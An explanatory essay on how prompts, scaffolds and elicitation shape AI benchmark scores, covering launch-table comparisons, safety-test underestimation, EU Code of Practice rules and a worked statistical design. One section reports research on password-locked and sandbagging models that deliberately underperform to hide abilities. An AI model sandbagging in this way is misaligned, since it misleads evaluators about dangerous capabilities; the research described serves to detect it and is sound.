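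One objection to this definition is that developers could attach a narrow enough claim to any score, even "100% with the answer key", and truthfully say that it was not inflated. But few people would be impressed by that claim once they read it. A score published without any stated conditions is more dangerous, because readers will take it as a forecast for their own use. An evaluator should judge such a score as a forecast of that kind, even if a footnote discloses the preamble.

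On this definition, GPT-6 Astra's FrontierCode score can be inflated as a claim about how the model performs in other software, even if it isn't inflated as a claim about how it performs in Codex. Anthropic's additions to τ²-bench are compatible with a claim about how the model would perform for a company that tests its customer-service agent, notices recurring failures and revises its written policy to prevent them. If the additions raised the score, a company that deploys the model with its existing policy should expect worse performance.

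## Comparing models under the same prompt or the best prompt

Saying that one model beats another means comparing two scores, each obtained with a particular preamble. In a *matched-prompt comparison*, every model gets the same preamble. In a *best-effort comparison*, each model gets the best preamble found for it. The two methods can rank the same models differently because the same preamble rarely helps two models equally.

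### How advice changes the gap between two models

Suppose model A scores 70% without some piece of advice and 72% with it, while model B scores 66% and 76%. The *interaction* between model and prompt is the difference between their gains:

interaction = (A with advice − A without) − (B with advice − B without)

With the advice, model A's score rises from 70 to 72 and model B's rises from 66 to 76. The interaction is the difference between these gains, (72 − 70) − (76 − 66), or −8 points. It also equals the change in A's lead, (72 − 76) − (70 − 66), since A goes from 4 points ahead to 4 points behind. If both models had gained ten points, the interaction would be zero and A would lead by 4 points with or without the advice.

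Changing the prompt reverses the ranking of two models only if it raises the lower model's score relative to the leader's by more than the original lead, so models with similar scores switch ranks most easily. A model that gains more than another hasn't always made better use of the advice, since the other may have started near 100% with little room to gain.

Interactions are also hard to measure because the formula combines four scores, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and equally large, the interaction has twice the margin of error of a single score. On GPQA Diamond that would be about ±14 points, or somewhat less if all four scores come from the same questions.

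### Why the same prompt can be unfair

The same prompt can suit one model better than another. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which documents the tests for a model that Meta launched in 2026, gives an example from the benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro. In this benchmark, a model has to give the position of a button or other element on a screenshot. Meta asked for coordinates on a standard scale, but for Gemini it put the vertical coordinate first, as Google's documentation prescribes. With one fixed order for all models, a model could find the right button and still score zero because it swapped the two numbers. Meta left out the result for Grok 4.2 because it suspected that the model did not normally use this scale.

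The software connection to the model can have a similar effect. Evaluators often send requests to every model in a format that OpenAI introduced and most other providers accept. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model's score on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench differed by 23 points between this format and MiniMax's own.

A prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning also gives reasoning models an advantage, because only they reliably reason without being asked. This difference explains much of what a Stanford team found when it varied the prompts on an established leaderboard.

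### Six models under five prompting methods

The leaderboard belongs to HELM, the evaluation project whose designers chose not to tailor prompts to each model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. Only o3-mini ran as a reasoning model. The seven benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical tests, with 308 to 1,000 questions each.

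| Method | What the model receives | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | HELM's instruction, with no solved examples and no request to reason | 0 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in the template of DSPy, a program for building prompts | 138 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | The DSPy template with a request to reason step by step | 164 |
| BFRS | A request to reason and up to three solved examples found by random search | 1,741 |
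| MIPROv2 | A request to reason, with both the examples and the instruction found by search | 1,816 |

For the last two methods, the software collected examples from training questions and compared candidate prompts on separate validation questions, without using the test questions.

When Aali and colleagues used the best prompting method for each model, average accuracy rose by about 6 points over the baseline. The gain was 2.3 points for o3-mini, which reasons under any prompt, and 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. Almost all of the average gain came from asking the models to reason. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with the baseline, 61.4% with the DSPy template and 66.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning. The two search methods added only about 0.1 points more.

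The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the reversals.

| Benchmark | Model | HELM baseline | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini | 34.0% | 34.7% |
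| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.3% |

On MMLU-Pro, Claude gained 4.3 points and o3-mini gained 1.3, a difference of 3.0 points that moved Claude from 0.8 points behind to 2.2 ahead. Each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, and the margins overlap both before and after. Neither model has a clear lead in either case, so the reversal could easily be chance.

The evidence for the GSM8K reversal is much stronger. GPT-4o gained 9.6 points and Gemini gained 0.2, a difference of 9.4 points. Even if the errors in all four scores were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be only about ±4.5 points. GPT-4o's final lead of 6.5 points is also well beyond what chance would explain, although Gemini's earlier lead of 2.9 points was not.

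But the request to reason can't be the whole cause. GPT-4o already led Gemini by 84.6% to 77.3% under Zero-Shot Predict, which doesn't ask for reasoning, and Gemini had lost 6.7 points just from the move to the DSPy template. Something else may also have distorted the GSM8K scores, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got above 84.0% while the tiny Qwen3 4B reached 91.9%, and Qwen probably isn't better than Claude at grade-school math. Aali and colleagues limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, and this limit, or the way the grader extracted the answers, may have lowered some models' scores.

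The results on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations based on a patient's notes, are the clearest sign of an unfair shared prompt. With the baseline prompt, o3-mini led Claude by 13 points. When the prompt asked for reasoning, Claude matched o3-mini. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have arisen because o3-mini reasoned under the baseline prompt and Claude did not.

### How far the leaderboard moved

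Aali and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt can materially alter a leaderboard. This is true of single benchmarks, as Mizrahi and colleagues had found with paraphrases, but less true of the leaderboard as a whole. Ranked by average score, the six models come in the same order under the baseline and under their best methods: o3-mini, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. The gaps between them did change. For example, o3-mini's lead over Claude shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4.

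Taking each model's highest score on the test questions also biases the results upward, because the best of several scores can be partly luck. The five scores for o3-mini on MMLU-Pro average 76.9%, and its best, 78.4%, is 1.5 points higher, which could be due to chance. The bias has little effect on the overall finding. If every model had used Zero-Shot CoT, the average gain would have been 5.7 points, close to the 6 points for the best methods.

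Comparing the models at their best prompts narrows Claude's lead over o3-mini on MMLU-Pro. When both models used the same method, Claude led by 3.5 to 4.5 points under each of the three methods that ask for reasoning. Its lead was only 2.2 points when each model used its best method, because o3-mini scored highest with Zero-Shot Predict, which does not ask for reasoning. The same-method comparisons are therefore better evidence that Claude pulls ahead when the prompt asks for reasoning.

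The models date from May 2024 to August 2025, and five of the six were not reasoning models. Asking the leading models of late 2026 to reason should change their ranking much less, though changing the scaffold could still affect it.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

The best-known mismatched comparison is from December 2023, when Google introduced Gemini and announced on its website that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4%. Google noted in a footnote that the evaluations of earlier models used "different prompting techniques". Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also gives each model's score with the other's prompting technique, which the announcement left out.

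| Setup | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% |

In the second setup, the model writes 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agree on an answer, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the model's most likely answer when responding without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using separate validation questions.

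The announcement compared Gemini's score from the second row with GPT-4's from the first, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points. Using the second setup for both models would have reduced that lead to about 2.8 points. With five examples for both, GPT-4 would have led by 2.7. Switching from five examples to the second setup raised Gemini's score by 6.34 points and GPT-4's by 0.89, an interaction of about 5.5 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

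Matching the conditions would not have settled which model was better, because Gemini won one matched comparison and GPT-4 won the other. Someone who typed a question into a chatbot in 2023 got a single answer, not one chosen by a vote among 32, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wondered at the time when such a method would become available in the product. The five-example test wasn't much closer to ordinary use, since few people put solved exam questions before their own. For a customer willing to pay for 32 attempts, the 32-attempt comparison was the right one, and Gemini led in it.

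Other rows of the same table also compare models tested under different setups. On GSM8K, Gemini Ultra's 94.4% came from a majority vote over 32 answers. GPT-4's 92.0% came from a version with extra training that was given five solved examples. Claude 2 was given no examples, and Grok 1 was given eight. The table lists all these differences, but the text describes GPT-4's result as using the same prompting technique as Gemini's.

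### Launch tables in 2026

Four companies released major models in the first days of September 2026. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the sources of the numbers in the launch tables and argued that these four scores do not form a ranking. Each company had tested its own model under conditions it only partly disclosed. Google and Meta took their competitors' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

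That leaderboard offers a matched comparison. According to Epoch AI, every model on it runs in mini-SWE-agent, and each setup attempts all the tasks four times. But the top three models would be hard to separate even on a perfectly matched test, because a score near 74% on 113 tasks has a margin of error of about ±8 points, and first and third place are two tasks apart.

Marie also found that companies sometimes published very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while Meta's lists it at 68.3%. Google's table also lists 75.4%, but Google copied that figure from Anthropic. The differences are even larger on AutomationBench, another test for agents.

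| Table published by | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% | 7.3 points |
| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% | 3.6 points |

Opus leads in both tables, and its lead differs by less than 4 points between them, even though both models score more than 20 points higher in Meta's table. Taking one model's score from each table would give a badly wrong comparison, whichever model's score came from Meta's. Marie accepts reusing published scores if the source is clear and the conditions are the same, but he objects to tables that compare a new model, freshly tested at its best settings, with older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

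Meta took some precautions against this in its methodology for the first Muse Spark. For each rival, it used the more favorable of the developer's own score and its own measurement, with the highest reasoning setting available. On coding and agent benchmarks, it relied on the developers' figures whenever they existed. It also warned that its tools and system prompts might not be tuned for rival models, so its own measurements could understate those models' abilities.

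Muse Spark could still produce a comparison much like Gemini Ultra's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, an independent test gave it 39.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%. *Life After Llama*, a news article about the launch, reports these figures along with Meta's own result of 58% in "contemplating mode". In that mode, a scaffold has the model write several solutions, refine them over several rounds and combine them. A fair comparison would set the 58% against rivals' scores obtained with a similar amount of computation.Judged against the independent test's figures, it would give Muse Spark a misleading lead of about 13 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

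A single table can also mix matched and best-effort results. In Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, all the Terminal-Bench scores come from the benchmark's default scaffold. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google ran its own models in an internal version of its coding product and used the scores that rival companies reported for their models.

### What each kind of comparison can answer

A matched comparison has the advantage that the evaluator deliberately changes only the model. Outsiders can repeat the test cheaply, and no company can win by spending more time on its prompts. Epoch AI considers a standardized scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. But the result holds only for the setup the evaluator chose. Willison says the SWE-bench leaderboard's shared system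 prompt makes the comparison fair but leaves the quality of better prompts and scaffolds unmeasured.

A best-effort comparison avoids holding a model back with a setup that doesn't suit it. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best AI systems can do. It says both approaches have obvious drawbacks, especially for reproducibility, and take extra engineering work.

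In a best-effort comparison, nobody can tell when the search for better prompts is complete. If model A scores 80% and model B scores 75%, an untried prompt might raise B to 85%. Apart from luck, each score is only a minimum for what the model can do, so the model with the lower score may be the more capable one. Developers also know their own models best and have the most reason to keep improving those models' prompts, so a developer's comparison of its own model with a competitor's partly reflects how much effort went into prompting each one.

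One way to limit this problem is to run the same prompt search for every model, as the Stanford study does with the BFRS method. Each model attempts the same training questions, the software collects the ones that model answers correctly, and the search tries the same number of combinations for every model. The final prompts differ, but no engineer puts extra work into one model's prompt. The result still depends on the search method, which may suit some models better than others.

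The right choice depends on the decision that the scores are supposed to inform.

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Which model will work best in our product if we leave its prompts alone? | Matched, with the product's own prompts |
| Which model should we choose if we will then tune the prompts for it? | Best-effort, with the same search for each model |
| Is the new version of a model better than the old one in the same software? | Matched, with prompts that nobody tuned for either version |
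| Could a skilled attacker get this model to do something dangerous? | Best-effort for that model, with no need for a ranking |

Matched and best-effort testing sometimes give nearly the same comparison. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark with questions about large codebases, has results for two models both in a shared scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and in their developers' own products. GPT-5.4 scored 36.3 in the shared scaffold and 40.8 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30.0 in the shared scaffold and 33.3 in Claude Code. The gains were 4.5 and 3.3 points, so GPT-5.4's lead grew by only 1.2 points. The leaderboard puts three of these four entries in joint second place, which suggests that the lead is uncertain.

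### Comparing models with people

Comparisons between models and people raise the same problem, because people in experiments usually get instructions and practice. Andrew Lampinen examined one case in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). These structures have clauses inside other clauses, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old," where the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns between them. Earlier research had concluded that language models handle such sentences less reliably than people do.

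In earlier research on nested sentences, people received instructions and training on the task, while the models got only the test sentences. Lampinen gave large language models a simple prompt that contained much less than the people's training. The models then did consistently better than the people had, and also handled sentences more deeply nested than any in the human experiment.

The original comparison thus had scores only for people with training and models without it, two of the four that the formula for the interaction requires. Lampinen added the third by giving models a prompt. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first, which gives a rough idea of the fourth score, for people without training. When both people and models get some preparation, the evidence that people are better at this task disappears.

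Giving people and models the same text wouldn't make the comparison equal either. People who volunteer for an experiment know they are in one and try to work out what the researchers want. A model without a prompt gets no sign that anyone is testing its grammar, but large models are trained on far more text than any person could read. An evaluator has to decide which of these differences matter for the claim, just as when comparing two models.

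Google claimed that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, but the model had more help than the people. The human score of 89.8% is an estimate based partly on the results of exam candidates, who each answered once. Gemini scored 90.04% with 32 attempts at every question. The difference of 0.24 points is smaller than the margin of error of Gemini's score, about ±0.5 points. When Gemini was given five solved examples and answered each question once, it scored 6 points below the human estimate.

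## Missing guidance in safety tests and published research

In a safety test, a score that is too low is usually a more serious error than one that is too high, whereas buyers of an advertised model mainly have to worry about inflated scores. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, and may conclude from a low score that a model is safe to release. If the model failed only because it had a poor prompt or lacked tools, a user with better ones may later get it to succeed.

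Suppose a developer has decided to add strict safeguards to any model that completes at least half the tasks in a hacking test. Its new model completes 35% with a plain prompt and 55% with better tools and instructions. If the developer sees only the first figure, it will release the model without the safeguards. An exaggerated score is also harmful because it leads to needless restrictions, but the developer can lift those later, whereas it can't take back a model that others have downloaded.

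A single real success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that one setup didn't work, and nobody can try every prompt.

Safety evaluators can therefore accept some practices that would be unfair in a product comparison. In its 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best. Picking the highest score tends to overstate ability, but in a safety test that is the more cautious error.

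### METR's tests of o1 in 2024

METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks that require an agent to work independently or do AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently establish an upper limit on their abilities.

METR had about ten days with the models, and a small amount of work on the scaffold raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models seemed good at reasoning and planning. The scores are therefore a poor upper limit on what the models can do, since another week of work might have raised them again.

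METR later tested an early version of the full o1. In a discussion of that test, commentators put the share of "spurious" failures, METR's term for those with an easy fix, at 70%. A member of METR's team replied that the group applied the term broadly, and that with earlier models only about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a test could understate an agent's ability. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, 42 of its 60 failures would be spurious, and fixing half of those could raise its score to as much as 61%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an agent can still fail a task after the evaluator removes one obstacle.

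Developers outside OpenAI also kept finding better setups after the release. According to METR's staff, scaffolds such as AIDE substantially improved o1-preview's coding. The American and British government AI institutes also tested a pre-release version of o1. They described their findings as a preliminary, partial assessment at one point in time, and warned that an updated version of the model might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

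Scaffold work may matter less for newer models. In METR's 2026 comparison, Claude Code and Codex did not significantly outperform plainer scaffolds. But the comparison covered only two models and didn't test whether further training would have raised their scores.

### Models with hidden abilities

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can say how much of it a test has missed. Researchers get around this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a *password-locked* model, which they train to do a task well only when the prompt contains a certain password. The model's score with the password is the score that elicitation should reach without it.

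*The Elicitation Game*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared elicitation methods on such models. The researchers also built a tougher kind of locked model using *circuit-breaking*, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing, here when the password is missing. Prompting alone could recover the hidden ability in both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it in the tougher kind on a programming task.

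An evaluator who tried only prompts on that programming task would have wrongly concluded that the model could not write the programs. Evaluators still can't safely rely on prompting despite the multiple-choice result, because dangerous tasks such as hacking are more like programming, requiring a long series of correct steps rather than a one-letter answer. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

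*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a locked ability, even when they all came from a narrow subject area. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

Training can also teach a model a new ability, but by Donoway and colleagues' measure, improvement after only a few demonstrations suggests that the model already had the ability. Whether the ability was new matters less if the likely attacker could do the same training, as anyone can when a model's weights are public.

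Tests on artificially locked models may overstate how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examined models that *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. One team prepared the models, and another tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. Training did bring out hidden abilities, but according to the paper, this may be easier with password-locked models than with a model that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning. With only ten models and one detection team, the study was too small to estimate how often such methods work.

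Fine-tuning could fail for more ordinary reasons too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do a task best with a strategy no human would use, so training it to imitate human demonstrations could hold it back. The training might also need more examples than the evaluator has.

### What a failed attempt can show

If any failure might be due to the prompt, it seems that no test could show that a model is safe. A critic of a negative result can always ask for one more prompt, tool or week of work. Taken literally, this demand is impossible to meet. The fixed network built by Qiu and colleagues illustrates that "no prompt could get this model to do it" may be false even of a harmless model. A developer that had to prove that claim could never release anything, and the tests would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

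The best reply is a narrower claim that specifies a realistic user and a budget. For example, an evaluator might report that three experienced security researchers spent two weeks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, gave it a command line and web access, and never got it to break into the test network in 50 attempts. Someone could disprove this claim by succeeding within the same limits. But a success would be weak evidence of the danger the model adds if the user already knew how to break in and wrote every step into the prompt.

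The number of attempts is an important part of the budget. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 50 attempts all fail, p could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate the chance of 50 failures in a row is 5%. At the same success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. So 50 failures are reassuring about a user who tries once or twice, but not about one who can make many attempts and recognize a success.

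A released model also has far more users than evaluators, and those users have years to experiment. Evaluators can compensate by starting with advantages that most users lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version without refusal training, which OpenAI used in some of its early biology tests. If the model still fails, the result is stronger evidence about what ordinary users could achieve than a failure by the public version would be. But better scaffolds can make even a careful result out of date, as happened with o1-preview.

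### What the rules require

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) takes a similar approach. It applies to the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risks of underestimating a model and of the model deceiving its testers. The Code lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra computation as ways to do this.

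It also requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to run tests that reflect expected use, for instance with equivalent tools and scaffolds. The European Commission refers to this rule in its guidance on AI agents.

The Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded the attackers in these tests should be, but its rules on protecting models from theft provide an example of how to do so. They describe one adversary as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

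The Code is more specific about resources. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, well over the roughly ten days METR had with o1-preview. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

Under the Code, developers don't need independent outside tests for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on certain lightweight benchmarks, so a weak prompt could help it qualify by lowering its score. The Code limits this risk by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors and by applying its evaluation rules to these benchmarks too.

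Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies set out their own testing rules in safety frameworks. METR (2025) hosts a framework text, with the parts taken from the Code marked, that requires state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". In the hacking example above, a 10-point margin would have lowered the threshold for safeguards from 50% to 40%. The model's score of 35% would still not have triggered them, though it scored 20 points higher with better tools and instructions.

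Developers' reports varied widely before enforcement began. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed about their dangerous-capability tests by November 2025. In the table, "helpful-only" versions are models that developers train to comply with requests instead of refusing them.

| Developer | Model | Elicitation reported |
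|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompts revised after studying failures, tools, scaffolds, longer reasoning, five attempts on some virology questions, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Tools, prompts, scaffolds, 12 attempts on hacking challenges, helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Llama 4, Grok-4, R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

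OpenAI did not specify which of its prompts, scaffolds and specially trained versions it used in each test. The five developers in the last row may have done elicitation work without reporting it, so readers can't tell whether a low score they report is reassuring.

### Old models in published research

Academic papers can underestimate AI in the same way. A paper might test an inexpensive model with a bare prompt, no reasoning and no tools, then conclude that AI in general can't diagnose patients. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how far the models in published research trail the best ones available.

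They searched a database of research papers for titles that mention language models and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task. The main subjects of the study were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150:

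gap = index of the best model available at the time of the test − index of the best model in the paper

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the index of the model tested and that of the best available model was 10.45 points. For example, if a paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an index of 142.0, when the best available model had an index of 149.9, the gap would be 7.9 points. The best available models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap amounts to roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. About 17% of papers tested the best model available.

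The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, unless the model came out later than that. The table shows how much the median depends on this assumption.

| Assumed date of tests with no stated date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
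| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| None (only the 746 papers with a stated date) | 3.52 |

The last figure involves no guesswork, but it comes from a small group of papers that may not be typical. Medical papers, for example, include a date much more often than coding papers. It is also sometimes unclear which model was tested, because many papers name only "ChatGPT". The main analysis treats this as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the most likely version for each date instead reduces the median gap to 9.01.

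The gap reflects only which model the researchers tested, because the index gives each model one score regardless of how they prompted it. A paper that used the best available model with a terrible prompt would have a gap of zero.

Besides age, part of the gap comes from researchers choosing a weaker model when the same company had a better one from around the same time. In 4,014 papers where this happened, the better model led by a median of 12.63 points. But 2,588 of those papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which only just meets the study's rule that the two release dates be within 90 days. Correcting GPT-4's release date by one day removes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

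Gringras and Salahshoor checked separately whether papers reported their prompts and their settings. In the full texts, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 21.2% of papers that tested a model capable of reasoning stated whether reasoning was on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied. These figures don't measure the quality of the prompts, since a paper that describes a poor prompt counts as having disclosed it.

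The study also illustrates how the effects of weak setups could add up. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and the scaffold, to reach 9.9%. This is weak evidence about the effect of setup alone, because six of the nine steps are estimates and several, including the three based on direct measurements, also switch to a different model.

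An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. If old models were the main reason for negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than those with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found no such difference. Their estimate was −0.29 points, with a confidence interval from −0.79 to +0.20. They didn't rerun any tests, so the study can't show how many negative findings a newer model or a better prompt would overturn.

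## How evaluators can control for the preamble

Evaluators who run their own tests can vary the preamble deliberately and keep the rest of the setup the same.

### Two models and four preambles

Suppose an evaluator has 600 multiple-choice questions about electrical circuits and wants to know whether a piece of advice helps model A, model B or both (all numbers in this experiment are invented). The evaluator tests each model with each of four preambles, which makes eight combinations. Researchers call this a *factorial design*.

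| Preamble | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Filler | 300 tokens on the history of lighthouses |
| Strategy | 60 tokens of advice, such as "describe the circuit before you calculate", then 240 tokens on lighthouses |
| Strategy and knowledge | The same 60 tokens of advice, then 240 tokens of circuit formulas |

All eight combinations use the same answer format and grading program. The three preambles with text are the same length because the prompt's length and the question's position in it could affect the score regardless of what the preamble says.

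Comparing the filler preamble with no preamble measures the effect of extra text. Comparing the strategy preamble with the filler preamble measures the effect of the advice at equal length. The last preamble replaces the text about lighthouses with formulas, so comparing it with the strategy preamble shows how much the model gains from facts it lacked or failed to recall.

Filler is an imperfect control because irrelevant text can distract a model. The last preamble contains no filler, so part of its advantage over the strategy preamble could come from removing the distraction. The first comparison gives a rough estimate of that part. If filler lowers a model's score by one point, distraction can't easily explain a seven-point gain. Real prompts wouldn't include the filler either, so an evaluator who wants to know what users would gain should add a fifth preamble with the advice alone.

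The evaluator next splits the questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for informal exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, calls these shares a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in a set usually matters more. Here the evaluator explores with 5 questions, tunes with 195 and keeps 400 for the final test. Tuning needs fewer questions because the choice is among only a few wordings, and the final test needs more because the effects may be just a few points.

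The evaluator tries several versions of the advice on the 195 questions, picks the one with the best average across both models, and then freezes all four preambles. Each model answers the 400 held-out questions five times with each preamble. Runs with different preambles should alternate over the same days, because a provider can change how it serves a model without notice. If all the filler runs came first, such a change could look like an effect of the advice.

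The table shows how many of the 400 questions each model answered correctly in at least three of the five runs.

| Preamble | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 (70%) | 260 (65%) |
| Filler | 276 (69%) | 256 (64%) |
| Strategy | 284 (71%) | 280 (70%) |
| Strategy and knowledge | 300 (75%) | 308 (77%) |

### Testing the advice on the same questions

With the strategy text, model B scores 6 points higher than with filler. Both scores come from the same 400 questions, so the evaluator can look at which answers changed. If the scores came from different sets of questions, the margin of error on the gain would be ±6.5 points, and the gain could be luck.

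| Model B (invented counts) | Right with strategy | Wrong with strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Right with filler | 236 | 20 |
| Wrong with filler | 44 | 100 |

The 336 questions with the same result under both preambles say nothing about which preamble is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 64. If the advice made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss, and about 32 would improve. In fact 44 improved and 20 got worse. The test statistic is

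χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (44 − 20)²/(44 + 20) = 9

where b is the number that improved and c the number that got worse. A value of 9 or more would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The standard error of the gain also depends mainly on the questions that changed:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

With n = 400, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the gain is 6 points with a margin of ±3.9. Pairing the answers cuts the margin by about 40% without extra runs.

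Model A's answers improved on 30 questions and got worse on 22. The gain is 2 points with a margin of ±3.5, and χ² is 1.2, so chance would easily produce a gain of this size.

McNemar's test is valid only if the evaluator chose both prompts without looking at the test answers. Mizrahi and colleagues used it to compare the original instructions of ten language tasks with the best paraphrases for four older OpenAI models, and 26 of the 40 differences were significant. But they used scores on the test questions to choose among the last ten paraphrases, so some of these differences probably reflect luck.

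The test also requires a single verdict per question, and reaching it by majority vote over five runs discards information. A question that model B gets right three times with filler and five times with the advice counts as unchanged, although the advice made the model more reliable. The evaluator should also average the five runs for each question under each preamble and compare the averages.

Researchers at Princeton University recommend publishing the variation between runs for each task. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidelines, they point out that two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails the same tasks, a developer can work on those tasks or keep them away from the agent. An agent that fails different tasks each time is hard to rely on for anything. The group ran every task five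 times in its own tests of 14 models.

### Does the advice help one model more than the other?

The advice had a significant effect on model B but not on model A. Concluding that it helps B more would require a direct test of the difference between the two gains (the interaction), which here is 2 − 6, or −4 points.

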